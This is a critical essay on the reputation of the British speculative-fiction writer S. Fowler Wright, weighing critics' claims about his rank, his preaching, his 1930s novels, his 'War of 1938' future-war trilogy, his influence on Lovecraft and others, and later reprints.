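A reader can reject Wright's opinions on birth control and cars and still rate him highly as a writer. His admirers rank him with Wells among the British authors of speculative fiction, while his detractors think he followed Wells too closely, preached at his readers and wrote too fast. They disagree most about the roughly thirty novels he published in the 1930s.

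### The case for a high rank

Brian Stableford has done more than anyone else for Wright's reputation. *Against the New Gods* (Stableford, 1983) discusses the speculative fiction over forty-three pages of the journal *Foundation*, and appeared two years before his history of the scientific romance. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Stableford argues that Wright was one of the tradition's central contributors in the twentieth century, and that *The Amphibians* is the first proof of this. The Encyclopedia entry supports that view, calling Wright "a strikingly original writer", but it is hardly independent because Stableford co-wrote it.

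Everett F. Bleiler and his son Richard reached a similar verdict in their reference book *Science-Fiction: The Early Years* (1990), calling Wright "the major British writer of genre science fiction between Wells and the moderns". The word "genre" seems to exclude Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World* (1932), and perhaps Olaf Stapledon, a philosopher who wrote *Last and First Men* without knowing the science-fiction magazines. Without those two, Wright's rivals were mostly lesser-known novelists such as John Gloag and Neil Bell. The claim is much harder to defend if Stapledon counts as a genre writer.

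The foreword to the 1951 Galaxy paperback of *The World Below* gives the fullest reasons for admiring Wright. It ranks the book as the outstanding work of science fiction between Wells's early romances and Stapledon's future histories. It calls the book almost unmatched for "sheer alien concept" and credits Wright's restraint and logic with making the marvels believable. It also describes the story as a serious study of human fatigue, in which the Dwellers are brilliant but worn out, the Amphibians are serene but lack the strength to act, and the man from the twentieth century can found a new human race if he comes back with a woman. This reading depends on treating both peoples as branches of mankind, which is doubtful because the Amphibian speaks of the narrator's race as distinct from the Dwellers.

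The foreword is unsigned, and the bibliographic record for World Editions' *Foreword (The World Below)* (1951) lists its author as "uncredited". Everett Bleiler probably wrote it. The paperback's copyright page credits Shasta Publishers, a Chicago firm that issued the novel in hardback in 1949, and a library catalogue attributes that edition's introduction to Bleiler. If the paperback reused his introduction, two of the three strongest endorsements of Wright come from one critic, forty-one years apart.

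Other admirers have been more measured. Silverberg (2014), in *Robert Silverberg's Reflections*, recalled that *The World Below* made a profound impression on him at about fourteen, as did far-future novels by Stapledon, Arthur C. Clarke and Jack Vance, but that when he reread it he found it "both more and less than the book I remembered". The 1987 guide *Anatomy of Wonder*, quoted in a bookseller's description of Wright's Shasta edition, similarly credits the novel with "great imaginative power and many admirable elements".

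### Debts, sermons and haste

Wells influenced the whole tradition of scientific romance, including Wright. Hughes observes in *British "Scientific Romance"* that Stableford traces all the other authors in his history back to Wells's example. Wells's influence therefore cannot explain why Wright should rank below the rest of them.

The complaint that he preaches is stronger. Mary Weinkauf put it in the title of the only book about him, *Sermons in Science Fiction* (1994), a short survey of his novels by theme that set out to weigh his strengths and weaknesses. Ordinary readers make the same complaint. One reviewer of *The World Below* on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing admires the landscapes but says that the treatises on government, justice and reason bring the story "to a screeching halt". The treatises do slow the story, but they include the Amphibian's verdict on mankind and the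 trial of the judges, without which the book would be a much more ordinary adventure.

Richardson reports that some critics thought Wright's pace lowered the quality of his work, but she is discussing the mysteries he wrote during the Second World War, so it would be unfair to apply the remark to everything after *Deluge*. Wright may have written quickly because he needed the money, since Hughes puts him among the writers who "managed a bare subsistence" from this kind of fiction.

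Wright also never became the social commentator he hoped to be. He had some standing in the 1930s, when the *Daily Express* named him one of "the ten best brains in Britain", a detail Faig and Haden take from Stableford. He also wrote a book on colonial policy, *Should We Surrender Colonies?* (1938). But Wells had a worldwide audience, and in 1934, the year Wright went to Germany, Wells interviewed Stalin in Moscow.

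### Did he decline in the 1930s?

The Encyclopedia says that Wright's stand-alone novels repeat the themes of his larger works "with less intensity" and that by the late 1930s he was succumbing to old age. The books suggest a less regular pattern.

*Dream, or The Simian Maid* (1931) is an ambitious novel in which a modern woman's consciousness travels back to a lost prehistory, where she lives in the body of an evolved primate and joins a fight for survival against ratlike predators. According to the Encyclopedia, Wright took his philosophy to further extremes here than before. He planned the book as the first of a trilogy, but the second, *The Vengeance of Gwa*, came out in 1935 under the name Anthony Wingrave, without the passages that would have linked it to the first. The third, *Spiders' War*, did not appear until 1954.

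He also wrote four lost-race tales, adventure stories in which travellers find an unknown people in a remote place. The first and best known, *The Island of Captain Sparrow* (1928), recalls Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau*. The degenerate descendants of a pirate crew hunt satyr-like beast-men on a Pacific island, and a girl who has grown up wild there shows what Wright admired in nature. *Time*'s reviewer enjoyed the "hair-raising escapes" but predicted that people would remember Wright for *Deluge*. That prediction, made before his supposed decline, was right. *Beyond the Rim* (1932) takes place in an Antarctic with a mild climate. The Encyclopedia calls it "determinedly eccentric" and has little praise for *The Screaming Lake* (1937) or *The Hidden Tribe* (1938).

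In *Power* (1933), a man with a highly destructive weapon tries to blackmail the world. This was a stock plot, but Wright gave the man more generous aims than most such characters have. The idea suited Wright because it let him return to the question of who may make rules for other people, this time with a ruler whose only claim to authority is force. According to the Encyclopedia, though, the book "ultimately fades into a mere thriller".

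Critics have paid little attention to the crime novels. *The Bell Street Murders* (1931) is of some interest to science-fiction readers because its plot involves an invention that records moving images on a screen. Its sequel, *The Secret of the Screen* (1933), is of almost no interest to them. Faig and Haden repeat the view that the mysteries are mostly potboilers, but admit they have not seen them.

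The historical novels are the best evidence against a general decline, but historians of science fiction rarely mention them. Faig and Haden quote the *Spectator*'s 1930 review of *Elfwin*. The reviewer struggled with the many Danish and Saxon names in the first chapter but praised Wright for avoiding sentimentality and telling his story "with the utmost directness". The novel apparently has few of his usual speeches, so he could leave them out when he chose. *David* (1934), about the biblical king, is reputed to be the best of his historical fiction.

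Wright still had his talent in 1938, when he published *The Adventure of Wyndham Smith*, which even the Encyclopedia calls vivid. But he had spread that talent over too many books. His routine books outnumber the ambitious ones, and some of the ambitious ones, like *Power*, become routine before the end.

### The war of 1938

Wright's trip to Germany led to his most topical fiction. In March 1935 the *Sunday Dispatch* began to serialise "The War of 1938", which became the book *Prelude in Prague* later that year. It is a future-war novel, written to warn its first readers of a coming war. According to the publisher's summary of the 2009 reissue, Hitler rearms Germany, forces Europe to accept the occupation of Austria and then presents Czechoslovakia with an ultimatum.

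*Prelude in Prague et seq*, an essay on the air-power history blog Airminded, describes how the novel's German bombers destroy Prague in one night. They wreck the city's main pumping station early on, so nobody can put out the fires. The novel ends with the British cabinet in session, minutes before the deadline of a German ultimatum that threatens London with the same fate. Many people between the wars feared such a "knock-out blow", an air attack so heavy that it would win a war almost at once.

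Wright got a good deal right. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and was threatening Czechoslovakia within months. That September the Auckland Star ran the headline *Prague Expects German Invasion* (1938). Fear of bombing also weighed on British ministers during the crisis.

But the war he predicted for 1938 did not happen. At Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take the Czech borderlands, and the Czechs gave them up without fighting. German troops entered an undamaged Prague in March 1939, after Göring had threatened to bomb it to make the Czech president give way. War began that September, over Poland. Wells came closer in *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), where war begins with a clash between Germans and Poles in January 1940, four months later than the real one.

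Wright's foresight was also less rare than the 2009 summary suggests when it says that people in 1935 thought the idea of Hitler as a would-be conqueror absurd. In a 1939 letter to The Spectator, *Journalists as Prophets*, a reader pointed out that several British press correspondents had published such warnings as early as 1934. Austria was an obvious place to start, because Austrian Nazis had murdered the country's chancellor in a failed coup in July 1934.

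The Encyclopedia considers the two sequels, *Four Days War* (1936) and *Megiddo's Ridge* (1937), less prophetic. That is true of their politics but not of their air war. In *Four Days War* the Germans bomb London and other cities and kill tens of thousands, but Britain does not surrender, and its fighters and anti-aircraft guns work fairly well. Wright now thought that air forces would destroy each other faster than anyone could replace them, and that armies would have to finish the war. This is much closer to what happened from 1940 on than the destruction of Prague in a single night in the first novel. Airminded suggests that the fast new fighters of 1936 may have changed his mind.

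His view of Germany changed too. In the first book the Germans are brutal but not very different from anyone else. German bomber crews have orders to spare refugees, and the Czechs shoot a suspected spy without trial. In the sequels Germany is pagan and evil, its enemies are the "Christian allies", and an airman called von Teufel ("from the Devil") has replaced Hitler. The last volume ends just before a decisive battle at Megiddo, the biblical Armageddon.

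Airminded traces this change to the Nuremberg laws of September 1935. In the first book Perdita, a young Englishwoman, is half in love with a German airman, Captain Dürer. In the sequels she sees the forms that a German couple must complete for permission to marry, with photographs, measurements and medical histories. She is revolted, and Dürer largely drops out of the story. The dates fit, since the serial began six months before the laws. The laws explain the end of the romance better than they explain Armageddon, but Wright's treatment of them shows how he connected Nazism with his older complaints. In the same passage he writes that little personal liberty survived in England either, and blames advocates of birth control for degrading marriage there. He seems to have minded the insult to brides more than the racism, which is an oddly narrow objection to laws that took citizenship from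 German Jews.

As fiction, the trilogy gets worse as it goes on. Airminded finds the destruction of Prague effective, but notes that the British deaths in the second book, though far more numerous, mostly happen offstage, and calls the final story convoluted. Wright also brings in the death toll on Britain's roads at every opportunity. Of his 1930s work, these sequels best support the charge that preaching spoiled his novels.

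### Whom did he influence?

Wright helped Stapledon by printing his early work, but that does not show that he influenced Stapledon's novels. *Last and First Men* (1930) appeared five years after Wright's *The Amphibians*, and both describe other intelligent species replacing present-day mankind, but Stapledon could have found that idea in Wells.

The evidence about H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer, is better. Faig and Haden quote a 1933 letter in which he mentions receiving *The World Below* as a gift. They add that he later counted Wright among only three "masters" still writing, apparently because of that novel, so he had presumably read it. They also suspect that it influenced "The Shadow Out of Time", which Lovecraft began in November 1934. The dates make this possible, and both works put a modern man among a learned, inhuman race in a distant age. But the film *Berkeley Square*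 (1933), in which a man changes places with his ancestor, is a better-documented source for the story, and Lovecraft does not credit Wright with any part of it in any known letter.

Their suggestion about J. R. R. Tolkien is weaker still. They find it hard to imagine that Tolkien, who loved Anglo-Saxon Mercia, missed *Elfwin*, but they offer no evidence that he read it. The only work certainly derived from Wright's fiction is Stableford's *The World Beyond* (2009), which supplies the missing third part of *The World Below*. Stableford may have worked from a loose outline by Wright, though Faig and Haden could not confirm this.

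### Reprints and anthologies

American enthusiasts led the revival after 1945. In 1949 Arkham House published an enlarged edition of his story collection, and a fan magazine in Portland, Oregon, ran Thyril L. Ladd's essay "S. Fowler Wright: Master of Fantasy". Shasta printed only 3,500 copies of its edition of Wright's *The World Below*, of which he signed 500. The Galaxy paperbacks of 1951, which split the novel into two volumes, sold for thirty-five cents each and must have reached far more people.

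Later reprints were mostly for libraries and scholars. Arno Press put *Deluge* and *Dawn* in one volume in 1975, and Hyperion Press included *The World Below* in its "Classics of science fiction" the next year. When Wesleyan University Press published Stableford's edition of *Deluge* in 2003, *Publishers Weekly* called it a "landmark disaster novel" and described the new text as definitive. Between 2008 and 2010 Wildside Press reissued most of the speculative novels, some with misleading new subtitles. *Deluge* was subtitled "A Novel of Global Warming", although its flood comes from sinking land.

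"Automata" has appeared separately in anthologies about thinking machines. Groff Conklin reprinted its three episodes in *Science-Fiction Thinking Machines* (1954), and *Menace of the Machine: The Rise of AI in Classic Science Fiction* (2019) included it again. Such books introduce Wright to people who would never look for him by name, but they show only one side of his work.

Almost all of Wright's work is now free online, on a website that his family apparently runs, and Project Gutenberg added *The World Below* in June 2025. Faig and Haden noted in 2022 that nobody had written a full biography. The main addition since then is a six-page article by John P. Lethbridge, published in 2024 in a local-history magazine, *The Blackcountryman*. A biographer would have plenty to check, including Faig and Haden's unsourced report that Wright advised Churchill's wartime government on industrial production.
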